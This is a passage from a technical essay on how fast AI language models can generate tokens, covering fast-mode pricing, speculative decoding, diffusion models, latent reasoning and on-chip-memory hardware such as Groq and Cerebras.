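The study's figures for DeepSeek-V3 are less reliable. It reports 661 tokens per second for a single stream, roughly the speed the machine could reach if it had to read every expert for each token. The later version of LIMINAL reports 2,400 tokens per second.

Lian and colleagues also cite an older test on real hardware, which the software company Databricks ran on MPT-7B, a small open model. Larger batches raised total output 14-fold but made each token take four times as long. Generating each token four times as fast therefore reduced total output by more than nine-tenths, even for a model that fits easily on one chip.

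### What providers charge for speed

On 7 February 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that it said was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode. The fast mode cost $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, or six times as much per token (Willison 2026, *Claude*). At those speeds and prices, an hour of output from one fast copy cost as much as an hour of output from 15 standard copies. Anthropic recommended the fast mode for live debugging and quick code changes, and the standard mode for long autonomous runs (The Decoder, *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*).

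The premium for fast mode has since shrunk. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a guide on the website FindSkill, lists Anthropic's prices for that model as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at normal speed, and $10 and $50 in fast mode. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Fast mode*, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the newer Opus 5.5 and still gives the speedup as up to 2.5 times. At double the price per token and 2.5 times the speed, an hour of writing by one fast copy costs as much as an hour of writing by five standard copies.

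The premium fell from six times the standard price to two times while the promised speed stayed the same, so it can't be a precise measure of what speed costs. Pope attributes fast modes mainly to smaller batches and partly to speculative decoding, and better speculative decoding could have reduced the need for small batches. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower profit margin. The prices don't fit Erdil's account of demand very well either. If the value of speed rises with its cube, customers would value 2.5 times the speed at almost 16 times the price, so either both prices were well below what customers would have paid or buyers in 2026 care less about speed than buyers in 2024 did.

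OpenAI has two faster tiers for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Fast mode for API Customers* describes one that runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, much like Anthropic's. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces another, on Cerebras hardware, that is up to 14 times as fast as standard, at up to 750 tokens per second. Those figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?* (aishwari, 2026) reported on 14 August, the day after the announcement, that OpenAI had not published a separate price for the Ultrafast tier. *Ultrafast mode preview*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, said that only selected customers could use it and that access would expand as capacity grew. The published prices therefore cover speedups of about 2.5 times, a range in which running each copy faster still means giving up fairly few copies.

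### The human tax

Serving systems also give up some output to respond promptly to people, a loss that Lian and colleagues call the human tax. Besides keeping up with a reader, chat services aim to show the first word within half a second to two seconds. That early first word doesn't help an agent that waits for the complete answer.

Long prompts are the main difficulty. If a GPU processed a new prompt of 64,000 tokens in one go, every other stream would stall until it finished. Serving software therefore cuts the prompt into chunks and lets the other streams advance between them. The GPU has to read the weights again for each chunk, so smaller chunks shorten the stalls but reduce the GPU's total output.

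Lian and colleagues measured this with Qwen-2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. They simulated 1,000 agent sessions of ten rounds each, with no pauses between rounds, and compared chunks of 512 tokens with no chunking. The small chunks reduced output by 15 per cent with texts of 8K tokens, 40 per cent at 32K and 60 per cent at 64K.

At a chunk size of 8,192, typical of real services, the loss was far smaller. Output at 64K fell 17 per cent, from 5,130 to 4,260 tokens per second. (The 20.4 per cent in the study is the gain from removing the limit.) For simulated human users, who paused for about two seconds between requests, the loss was under 2 per cent.

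The study's headline range for the loss, 60 to 93 per cent, comes largely from earlier work. Its own measurements reach 60 per cent only with the smallest chunks and the longest texts. The upper end, 85 to 93 per cent, applies to systems that must deliver a token about every 20 milliseconds, close to the limit of their memory bandwidth. That target leaves almost no room for batching, so the loss there comes from the demand for serial speed. The practical gain from dropping the human latency targets looks modest so far. A prototype that did so produced 5.3 per cent more output than SGLang, a widely used serving system, and 1 per cent more than another.

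When no person is reading the output, an operator has little reason to match human reading speed. An operator with thousands of independent tasks can slow down every stream and finish more tasks per day, while one with a single long chain of reasoning would rather pay for speed.

### Multiplying copies by speed

Estimates of how much thinking AI could do often multiply the number of copies by the speed of each. *AI 2027*'s 300,000 copies at fifty times human speed would do the thinking of 15 million people, if one accepts the comparison. The multiplication is valid only if the hardware can run that many copies at that speed simultaneously.

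A forecast that takes the number of copies from a cheap service and the speed from a fast one can make a large error. LIMINAL's 128-chip machine runs 380 copies of Llama 3 405B at five times human speed, so 300,000 copies need about 790 machines. At fifty times human speed, each machine runs only 18 copies, and the same 790 machines would run about 14,000. Running all 300,000 at the higher speed would take nearly 17,000 machines, or more than two million chips. *AI 2027* gives its two numbers for the same month, so it doesn't necessarily make this mistake.

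There is also a limit to how much speed the operator can gain by running fewer copies. This machine can deliver at most 743 tokens per second to a single stream, so it cannot run even one copy of the model at 100 times human speed.

An operator with many machines can run them at different speeds, however. If one machine in a hundred runs a single copy at full speed and the rest run 380 copies each, total output falls by less than 1 per cent. A company could therefore run its most urgent chains of reasoning at top speed with little loss of other output, as long as there were few of them.

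## Getting more than one token from each pass through the model

Even when a single chain of reasoning runs alone on a whole machine, the memory and the links between chips limit the number of forward passes per second. Once it reaches that limit, it can run faster only if each pass yields more than one token. The usual way to do this is speculative decoding, which uses arithmetic units that a single stream would leave idle.

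### Speculative decoding step by step

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) starts from the observation that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. After "the United States of", even a tiny model will predict "America". A small draft model can therefore generate the next few tokens quickly, and the large model can then check them.

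Checking is cheap for the same reason that prefill is. The drafted tokens already exist, so the large model can push them through its layers together and read its weights only once. With four drafted tokens, the procedure is:

1. The draft model writes four tokens one after another, and the software records the probability q that the draft model gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass and computes its own probability p for each.
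3. Starting with the first token, the software accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q). It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all those after it. It draws a replacement from the large model's probabilities minus the draft model's, with negative differences set to zero and the rest scaled up to total 1.
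5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

Every pass yields at least one token, even if none of the draft is usable. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, the large model produced a 38-token sentence in nine passes.

The replacement rule preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose that after "Once upon a midnight" the draft model gives "dreary" 60 per cent and "clear" 40 per cent, while the large model gives them 90 and 10. The draft model proposes "dreary" 60 per cent of the time, and the software always accepts it. It proposes "clear" 40 per cent of the time, and the software accepts a quarter of those proposals, or 10 per cent of all cases. In the remaining 30 per cent, the software replaces "clear" with "dreary", the only word with a higher probability under the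 large model than under the draft model. The final text therefore has "dreary" in 90 per cent of cases and "clear" in 10, matching the large model's probabilities.

In general, the chance that the draft model proposes a given token and the software accepts it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The replacement step adds p − min(p, q), for a total of p. This holds for any draft model, so a bad one slows generation without reducing quality.

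In practice, speculative decoding can still change the text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found differences even when the software always picked the most probable token. They attribute these differences to rounding, which varies because a GPU adds numbers in a different order when it groups the work differently. The average length of answers also changed with batch size without speculative decoding, and using the method didn't make answers consistently longer or shorter.

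### How many tokens a pass yields

Let α be the acceptance rate, the average chance that the software accepts a drafted token, and let k be the number of tokens drafted. If that chance is the same for every token and independent of the others, Leviathan and colleagues' formula for the expected number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α<sup>k+1</sup>) ÷ (1 − α).

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and four drafted tokens, this gives (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) ÷ 0.2, or 3.36. Erdil gets 2.95 for the same case because he uses k instead of k + 1 in the exponent, which leaves out the final token the large model adds when it accepts the whole draft. The figures below include that token.

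| Acceptance rate | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | Unlimited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 |

Longer drafts soon stop helping unless the draft model is very good. For pairs of Llama models, Erdil estimated acceptance rates between 70 and 90 per cent.

Drafting takes time too. If the draft model proposes k tokens, and each of its passes takes a fraction c of the time of the large model's pass, the gain in speed is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + k × c. Liu and colleagues put c at about 12.5 per cent for Llama 3 70B with a draft model of one billion parameters. With that value, 3.36 tokens per pass make generation 2.2 times as fast. On a Rubin GPU, the limit of 274 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model would rise to about 610, or 73 times human speed on Steinhardt's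 scale. For Qwen3-8B with a draft model of 0.6 billion parameters, c was about 37.5 per cent, which would reduce the gain to 1.3 times.

A separate draft model is less useful when the operator spreads the large one over many chips to reach its top speed. In Erdil's simple latency model, Llama 3 8B can reach 966 tokens per second on H100s and Llama 3 70B can reach 234. A pass through the smaller model takes almost a quarter as long as a pass through the larger one, even though the smaller model has only a ninth of the weights. Drafting four tokens at a time would then make generation about 1.7 times as fast. Erdil's full model, which includes more delays, gives the 70-billion-parameter model a top speed of 189 tokens per second with speculative decoding, compared with 152 in a comparison of GPUs that seems to leave out speculative decoding.

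### Measured gains

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, running a single stream on one TPU. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, translation became 2.6 times as fast when the software drew tokens at random from the probabilities and 3.4 times as fast when it always took the most probable one. In the second case, a draft model with 800 million parameters raised the acceptance rate from 75 to 82 per cent, but the speedup fell to 1.7 times because drafting took longer.

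Later tests on reasoning models found smaller gains. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B at up to 1.64 times its normal speed with a 7-billion-parameter draft model, and longer drafts made it slower. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.64 to 1.80 times for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode with EAGLE-3, which adds a small trained layer to a finished model to guess upcoming tokens from the model's internal vectors.

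The speedup from drafting depends heavily on how predictable the text is. The simplest drafting method uses no draft model. It searches the earlier text for the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them. Liu and colleagues found that this method usually does worse than EAGLE-3, but was up to twice as fast when the model was editing code and its output repeated most of the prompt. It also improved over long chains of reasoning, which keep reusing the same variables, equations and phrases, but became less effective when the model wrote its final answer. Liu and colleagues estimate from a simulation that choosing the best drafting method at each point could make decoding up to 4.9 times as fast.

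The gains shrink on a busy machine because speculative decoding depends on idle arithmetic capacity. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding*, a 2025 paper, treats using all of that capacity as the upper limit for any such method. With four drafted tokens, each stream sends five tokens through the large model per pass. An H100 has a critical batch size of about 295 for a dense model, so passes start to take longer at about 59 streams. At about 200 streams, a pass takes 3.4 times as long, and the method gains nothing even if drafting takes no time.

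Measurements show the same decline. For EAGLE on Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues report that the gain on school maths problems fell from 1.73 with one stream to 1.21 with 128. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) reports a steeper fall for EAGLE-3 on the same model and test, from 1.93 to 1.14 with only 16 streams. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the model worked as a coding agent, and EAGLE-3 gave a gain of more than 2.5 with a single stream but was slower than plain decoding once the maximum batch exceeded 32. The large model rejected 53 per cent of the tokens drafted for the agent, so much of the checking was wasted. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) points out that the batch size depends on how many requests arrive, so a service can't simply choose a favourable one.

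For mixture-of-experts models, checking a draft requires reading more weights even with one stream, because five tokens use more experts than one. By Erdil's formula for experts, a model that activates one expert in 32 reads 3.1 per cent of them for one token and 14.7 per cent for five. The hypothetical model with 640 GB of experts and 20 GB of other weights would read 114 GB per pass instead of 40. If reading took all the time, producing 3.36 tokens per pass would make the model only 18 per cent faster. The real gain should be larger, since neighbouring tokens may use some of the same experts, and five tokens need no more exchanges between chips than one. On a machine where those exchanges take up most of the time, speculative decoding can still increase speed by nearly as much as the formula for a dense model suggests.

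Speculative decoding is already used with very capable models. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranked third among open-weight models, and its official version comes with an optional module for speculative decoding. The technique also helped NVIDIA reach 1,000 tokens per second with Llama 4 Maverick.

Some variants are faster but no longer follow the large model's probabilities exactly. *Margins, Not Windows* proposes one such variant, with a looser acceptance rule that raised the single-stream gain on the school maths problems from 1.93 to 2.43. An operator then has to test whether the answers are still as good.

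### Multi-token prediction

Developers can train the drafting part together with the main model instead of adding a draft model later. In multi-token prediction, extra layers learn to predict tokens further ahead while the main model learns to predict the next one. The main model still checks every token these layers predict, so using them as a drafter does not reduce output quality.

Liu and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, using graduate-level science questions. The software drafted three tokens per pass, with acceptance rates of 92 per cent for the first, 68 for the second and 38 for the third. If each rate is a share of all passes, a pass yielded on average 1 + 0.92 + 0.68 + 0.38, or almost three tokens.

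However, decoding became only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Drafting takes some time, and the extra experts that the drafted tokens need probably account for part of the gap. The acceptance rates fall because the public release of GLM-4.5-Air includes only the first prediction module, which its developers trained mainly to guess one token ahead, and the software has to reuse it for the second and third tokens. A model released with a separate module for each position might do better.

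### Diffusion language models

Speculative decoding still needs a model that can confirm each token in order, but diffusion does not. A diffusion language model starts with a block of placeholder or random tokens, predicts all of them at once, and then revises them over several passes until the text is coherent. Sankaralingam's study of LIMINAL argues that speeds far above 10,000 tokens per second will need new algorithms with more parallel work, and diffusion is one candidate.

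When a model predicts several tokens in the same pass, its choice of one can't depend on its choice of another. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, the model may fill the two positions with "New Angeles" and need another pass to correct the mismatch. Using fewer passes makes the model faster but leaves less opportunity to fix such errors.

Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model of this kind, in June 2026. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, and it writes blocks of 256 tokens. NVIDIA reports more than 1,100 tokens per second on an H100 with few users. Arxiviq's summary of Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives about 1,500 tokens per second, 7.1 times the speed of an ordinary version, at about 20 tokens per pass. Android Authority (2026) quotes a more cautious claim from Google, a speedup of up to four times.

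By arxiviq's figures, a block takes about 13 passes, and each pass takes 13 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as a pass of the ordinary version, so 20 tokens per pass don't make the model 20 times as fast. The passes are probably slower because 256 tokens together need almost all the experts. At one byte per weight, the chip has to read about 25 GB per pass instead of about 4 GB. A single stream also sends as many tokens through each pass as 256 ordinary streams would, so the chip has much less spare capacity for other users.

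Unlike speculative decoding, diffusion measurably lowers output quality. The next table compares DiffusionGemma with the standard Gemma 4 of the same size, using Google's own scores as Tech Jacks Solutions lists them. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second on an H100, according to Google | over 1,000 | about 250 |
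| MMLU-Pro | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2% | 82.3% |

On the science questions, the diffusion model makes about 1.5 times as many mistakes. Making up for this on a hard problem might take several attempts or a longer chain of reasoning, which would use up some of the time saved.

Mercury 2, which the company Inception released in February 2026, is a diffusion model trained to reason before it answers. Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2* advertises about 1,000 tokens per second on NVIDIA GPUs. *Mercury 2*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and their providers, lists 338 tokens per second, which appears to be a measured speed. Design for Online's *Inception* relays a Mercury 2 score of 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, below Google's figure for the small standard Gemma 4. Raw speed has not improved much since *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) reported 1,109 tokens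 per second on H100s for the smaller of Inception's two coding models.

Very fast models of any design can be weak. Celeris-1, a proprietary model of undisclosed size released in July 2026, generates about 1,580 tokens per second according to Artificial Analysis' *Celeris*, but scores 6 on the firm's Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53 in August, possibly on an earlier version of the index.

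Neither DiffusionGemma nor Mercury 2 shows that diffusion works at frontier capability, but developers may be able to try it on larger models at moderate cost. According to arxiviq, Google made DiffusionGemma by converting an existing Gemma model, using less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training.

### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model reasons in writing, it must reduce the result of every pass to one token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. Llama 3 70B computes the probabilities of the next token from a vector with 8,192 entries, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. Latent reasoning skips the written token and feeds this vector back to the first layer as the next input. The model returns to ordinary tokens when it writes its answer.

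A latent step takes as long as an ordinary pass, because the vector still goes through every layer, with the same reads from memory and the same exchanges between chips. The model saves time only if one step can replace several written tokens. If it could replace five, 100 steps per second would do the work of 500 tokens per second. The vector's 131,000 bits, compared with a token's 17, don't show that one step can replace that many tokens, since much of the vector may be redundant or irrelevant to the next step.

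Latent reasoning also makes training slower. During training, chips can process all the tokens of a written chain of reasoning together, but the model has to compute hidden vectors one after another. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that, as far as they knew in 2025, no leading company used latent reasoning in its frontier models, so its effect on the quality of those models' answers is uncertain. They suggested that the inefficient training was the reason, and in their scenario the leading company adopts the method in 2027. With latent reasoning, people could no longer check the model's reasoning by reading it.

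Latent reasoning doesn't combine easily with speculative decoding. The large model can check whether a drafted token is acceptable, but a drafted vector would almost never match the large model's own vector exactly. The software would have to accept near matches, and small errors could then build up over a long chain.

### Fewer, wider layers

Developers can also reduce the number of sequential steps in each pass by building a model with fewer but wider layers. Halving the number of layers and making each about 1.4 times as wide keeps the model the same size. In Erdil's approximation for large models, this change would cut the shortest time per token by 37 per cent, because extra depth slows a model spread over many chips more than extra width does.

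According to his full formula for the simple latency model, a version of Llama 3 70B with 40 layers instead of 80 could reach about 360 tokens per second on H100s, up from 234, and one with 20 layers could reach about 560. Cutting layers this way would hardly help on a single chip, which would still have to read as many bytes.

Developers already favour width over depth to some extent. In the dense models behind Erdil's square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in parameters goes with about three times as many layers, each five to six times as wide. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has over five times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but 48 layers instead of 80. Depth is therefore partly a design choice in large models, but these examples don't show how much capability a much shallower model would lose.

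If developers remove enough layers, the model will probably lose some ability, because each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. A 20-layer version of Llama 3 70B would have a quarter as many successive steps as the original in which to work something out before producing a token. It could compensate by writing out more intermediate steps, but each extra token requires another pass. If it needed 2.4 times as many tokens to solve a problem, it would finish no sooner than the original.

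## Chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory

A chip designer can speed up decoding without changing the model by storing the weights in SRAM, on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. A Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read all of its HBM. Groq's and Cerebras's chips, the two best-known designs of this kind, read all of their SRAM in two or three microseconds.

These chips hold far less data than GPUs, however. One Groq chip holds 500 MB. One Cerebras chip, which takes up an entire silicon wafer, holds 44 GB, less than a sixth of what a Rubin GPU holds. A large model therefore needs many of these chips, and newer manufacturing processes will hardly help. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras' first three wafers held 18, 40 and 44 GB, and the most common 3-nanometre process makes SRAM no smaller than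 the 5-nanometre process Cerebras uses now. Logic and memory already fill the wafer, according to Gear Live, so more SRAM would mean fewer cores.

The table compares the makers' figures. The CS-4 is Cerebras' newest system, which runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed.

| | Rubin GPU | One Groq chip | Groq rack (256 chips) | Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | Same wafer in CS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
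| Memory | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 128 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Bandwidth (TB per second) | 19.2 | 150 | 40,000 | 21,000 | 43,000 |
| Time to read all of it | 15 ms | 3.3 µs | 3.2 µs | 2.1 µs | 1.0 µs |

### Groq 3 LPX

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPUs, founded Groq to build chips without HBM. In December 2025 NVIDIA agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire Ross and most of his engineers, according to *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), a report from a chip industry conference. NVIDIA sells the technology as Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips, and announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production.

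Because each chip holds so little, many chips have to share a model and exchange partial results, as GPUs do. A Groq chip has 96 links of 112 gigabits per second each. Sending a 320-byte vector over one link takes 23 nanoseconds plus a fixed chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds, which is about 94 per cent of the total.

NVIDIA explains that on most systems the fixed delay comes from choosing a link, synchronizing the sender and receiver, and settling conflicts between transfers that need the same link. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chips, does all of this before the model runs. The chips have no caches or other features that would make an operation's duration unpredictable, so the compiler can set the exact clock cycles in which one chip sends each piece of data and another uses it. The chips also send finished results in 320-byte pieces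 while still computing the rest of a matrix multiplication, which hides part of the delay.

The 350 nanoseconds is the time for a single hop between two chips, whereas the 23 microseconds that a blogger measured on H100s is the time for a complete all-reduce. The real improvement is therefore smaller than the factor of 66 between the two numbers.

### Cerebras' wafers

Chipmakers normally print many identical chips on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 of them joined and runs wires across the gaps, which makes the WSE-3 a single chip about 21.5 centimetres square. It has 970,000 small cores, and Cerebras uses 900,000 of them, leaving spares so that the wiring can bypass the defects that occur on every wafer. Engineers can spread a layer over a whole wafer without the exchanges between chips that slow GPUs down, because partial results travel from core to core within the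 silicon.

Links between wafers have much less bandwidth. A WSE-3 can move only 150 GB per second on or off the wafer, a sixth of what Xie and colleagues list for a Blackwell GPU. They attribute this limit to the manufacturing process, which has to repeat exactly the same pattern 84 times. Extra link circuits for the edge of the wafer would therefore also appear in the middle, where they would be useless and take space from the cores.

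Each wafer holds a block of whole layers and passes one small vector per token to the next wafer. This is pipeline parallelism, which doesn't speed up a single stream, but one wafer is already very fast. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts the delay between wafers at 5 microseconds for the older CS-3, and at 3 microseconds through switches or 2 over direct links for the CS-4.

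The wafer also reverses the imbalance between memory and arithmetic that GPUs have. Cerebras advertises 125 million billion FLOPs per second, but that rate applies only when seven out of eight weights are zero. Without that sparsity, the rate is 15.6 million billion, or 0.74 operations for each byte the wafer can read. Decoding one stream with 16-bit weights takes one operation per byte, so even for a single stream, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights.

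### Weights built into the circuit

Taalas, a start-up founded in Canada in 2023, has built something close to what Gwern and the engineer who replied to Erdil had in mind. Its first chip, the HC1, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its circuits and cannot run any other model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. Taalas reports measuring over 17,000 tokens per second for one user in its own laboratory, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

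The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven per weight. That is too few for every weight to have its own multiplier, so the weights presumably share arithmetic circuits, unlike in the fully parallel machine that the engineer described. According to beAroundHere in *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*, the chip stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, which probably reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. Users can still adjust the model with small sets of additional weights.

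A model too large for one chip has to send data between chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, spread over many Taalas chips. If each chip held 8 billion weights, the model would need 84 chips. At 12,000 tokens per second, each token takes 83 microseconds, so a signal passing through all 84 chips in turn would have just under one microsecond per chip for both the calculation and the trip to the next chip. On Cerebras' fastest links between wafers, the trip alone takes twice that long. Taalas would need much faster links, or a layout in which several chips work on a layer together.

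### Speeds reported in 2026

The next table lists the highest single-stream speeds that companies and testers reported in 2026. It includes Xiaomi's GPU system for comparison.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | Taalas | Own laboratory, 3-bit and 6-bit weights |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 10,996 | NVIDIA | Demonstration on stage |
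| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 4,767 | NVIDIA | Median over coding questions |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | Prompts of 100,000 tokens, one request at a time |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | OpenAI | Smaller coding model |
| Eight GPUs | MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed | 1,000 | Xiaomi | Mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | OpenAI | Limited preview for selected customers |

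Only the figure of 3,431 tokens per second comes from an independent tester, and the test conditions favoured NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis took the median of 50 requests, sent one after another to a private system with no other users. The next-fastest service, at 870 tokens per second, was a public one shared by many customers. In a separate Artificial Analysis listing of eleven public providers of the same model, the fastest is SambaNova, at 488 tokens per second. NVIDIA's advertised fourfold lead therefore compares a system serving one user with systems serving many. The 3,431 figure is still good evidence of how fast one copy can run, because a copy that needed top speed would have the machine to itself.

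Gemma 4 31B is a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so it fits easily in one rack. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA did not say in its presentation how the rack would perform on mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters.

The best figure for a leading closed model is OpenAI's 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 90 times human speed on Steinhardt's scale. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras' website, Er (2026) calculates that this is 11 times the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Those comparisons use a maximum speed for GPT-5.6 Sol but typical speeds for the other two. The hardware may be capable of more, since Xie and colleagues believe a CS-3 can reach 2,000 tokens per second on frontier models and a CS-4 nearly 4,000.

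Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than GPUs. Xie and colleagues find this fair, assuming Blackwell GPUs reach about 100 tokens per second per user in normal service and 200 at most. Xiaomi's claim of 1,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs doesn't fit that assumption. It also exceeds Sol's speed on Cerebras' wafers, though Sol may be a much larger model, as OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. On-chip memory is clearly faster for small models, but its lead for the largest ones depends on which GPU system it is compared with.

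### When bandwidth stops being the limit

Groq's rack has so much bandwidth that reading the weights takes almost no time. Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits takes up 30.7 GB, and the whole rack reads 40 million GB per second:

- Reading: 30.7 GB ÷ 40 million GB per second = 0.77 microseconds.
- Arithmetic: 61.4 billion operations ÷ 315 million billion per second = 0.19 microseconds.

The formula that gave 48 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100 implies that this machine should produce 1.3 million. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second, or 291 microseconds per token. Reading the weights accounts for about 0.25% of that time. Even NVIDIA's figure of 10,996 tokens per second, or 91 microseconds per token, is more than a hundred times slower than the bandwidth would allow.

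The calculation rests on several assumptions, including the precision of the weights. NVIDIA writes that the test configuration involved no loss of precision, which could mean that each weight had 16 bits. In that case, reading them takes 1.5 microseconds and the limit is about 650,000 tokens per second, still 190 times the measured speed.

A more important assumption is that all 256 chips read their share of every layer at the same time. If each chip instead held its own layers and the chips took turns, only one chip's 150 TB per second would be in use. Reading the weights would then take 205 microseconds at 8 bits, and bandwidth would again be the main limit. NVIDIA attributes the rack's performance partly to "high tensor parallelism", meaning that many chips share each layer. Sharing each layer among only 16 chips would cut the reading time to 13 microseconds, or 4 per cent of the total.

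Speculative decoding would widen the gap. NVIDIA doesn't say whether it drafted tokens in these tests, but its results suggest that it did. On hardware with a fixed schedule, a pass should take the same time whatever the text is about. Yet the rack was 39 per cent faster on coding questions than in the main test, and a fifth of the coding answers came at 5,520 tokens per second or more. Code is easy to predict, so drafts of it succeed more often. A difference in how the two tests count tokens could also explain part of the speed increase, since Artificial Analysis applies one standard tokenizer to all models. If each pass yielded 3.4 tokens on average, the rack completed only about 1,000 passes per second, each taking almost a millisecond.

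The KV cache can't explain the gap. Reading all the memory in the rack takes 3.2 microseconds, and the cache takes up only part of that memory. Artificial Analysis also measured 3,382 tokens per second with 10,000-token prompts, slightly less than with prompts ten times as long. On a GPU, the longer prompts would have slowed the model down.

The remaining explanation is the delays between steps. If Gemma had 60 layers and the chips exchanged data twice in each, a token would need 120 exchanges. At 350 nanoseconds per hop, these would take 42 microseconds if each exchange needed only one hop. But an all-reduce among many chips takes several, and four hops per exchange would take 168 microseconds, more than half of the measured time. Data also takes time to move within each chip from memory through the arithmetic units to a link, whatever the bandwidth. NVIDIA's published account doesn't break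 down the 291 microseconds by cause. Its faster stage demonstration used the same rack, which suggests that much of the time depends on software and the text rather than fixed properties of the chips.

Cerebras' history supports the same conclusion. In August 2024, Willison (2024) reported the company's launch speeds for Llama 3.1 as 1,800 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model and 450 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model is spread across four wafers. Reading its 140 GB at 21,000 TB per second takes 7 microseconds in total, and four transfers between wafers take another 20, but each token took 2,200 microseconds. The 1,500 tokens per second that Gwern cites for a Llama model of the same size came from the same generation of wafer, so better software, probably including speculative decoding, must have more than tripled the speed.

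The CS-4 has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but Cerebras claims only a 30-fold gain in speed. Doubling the wafer's clock speed may still nearly double tokens per second, as Cerebras says. That gain would not show that bandwidth had been the limit, because a faster clock shortens every step on the wafer, including arithmetic and the movement of data between cores.

### Fitting a model with a trillion parameters

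At 8 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB. Four Rubin GPUs can hold that much. The next table shows how many SRAM chips are needed to hold the weights, with no room for KV caches.

| | Groq chips | Groq racks | Cerebras wafers | CS-4 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 2,000 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| 4 bits per weight | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce these numbers, because all the experts have to stay in memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 wafers for a context of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. By their estimate, the system requires over $20 million and a megawatt of power before it can produce its first token.

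KV caches take up much of the memory in such a system. For a text of 128K tokens, Llama 3 70B needs a 42.9 GB cache, which would fill almost an entire wafer. In May 2026, Cerebras' public services accepted at most 128K tokens per request. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half exceeded this limit.

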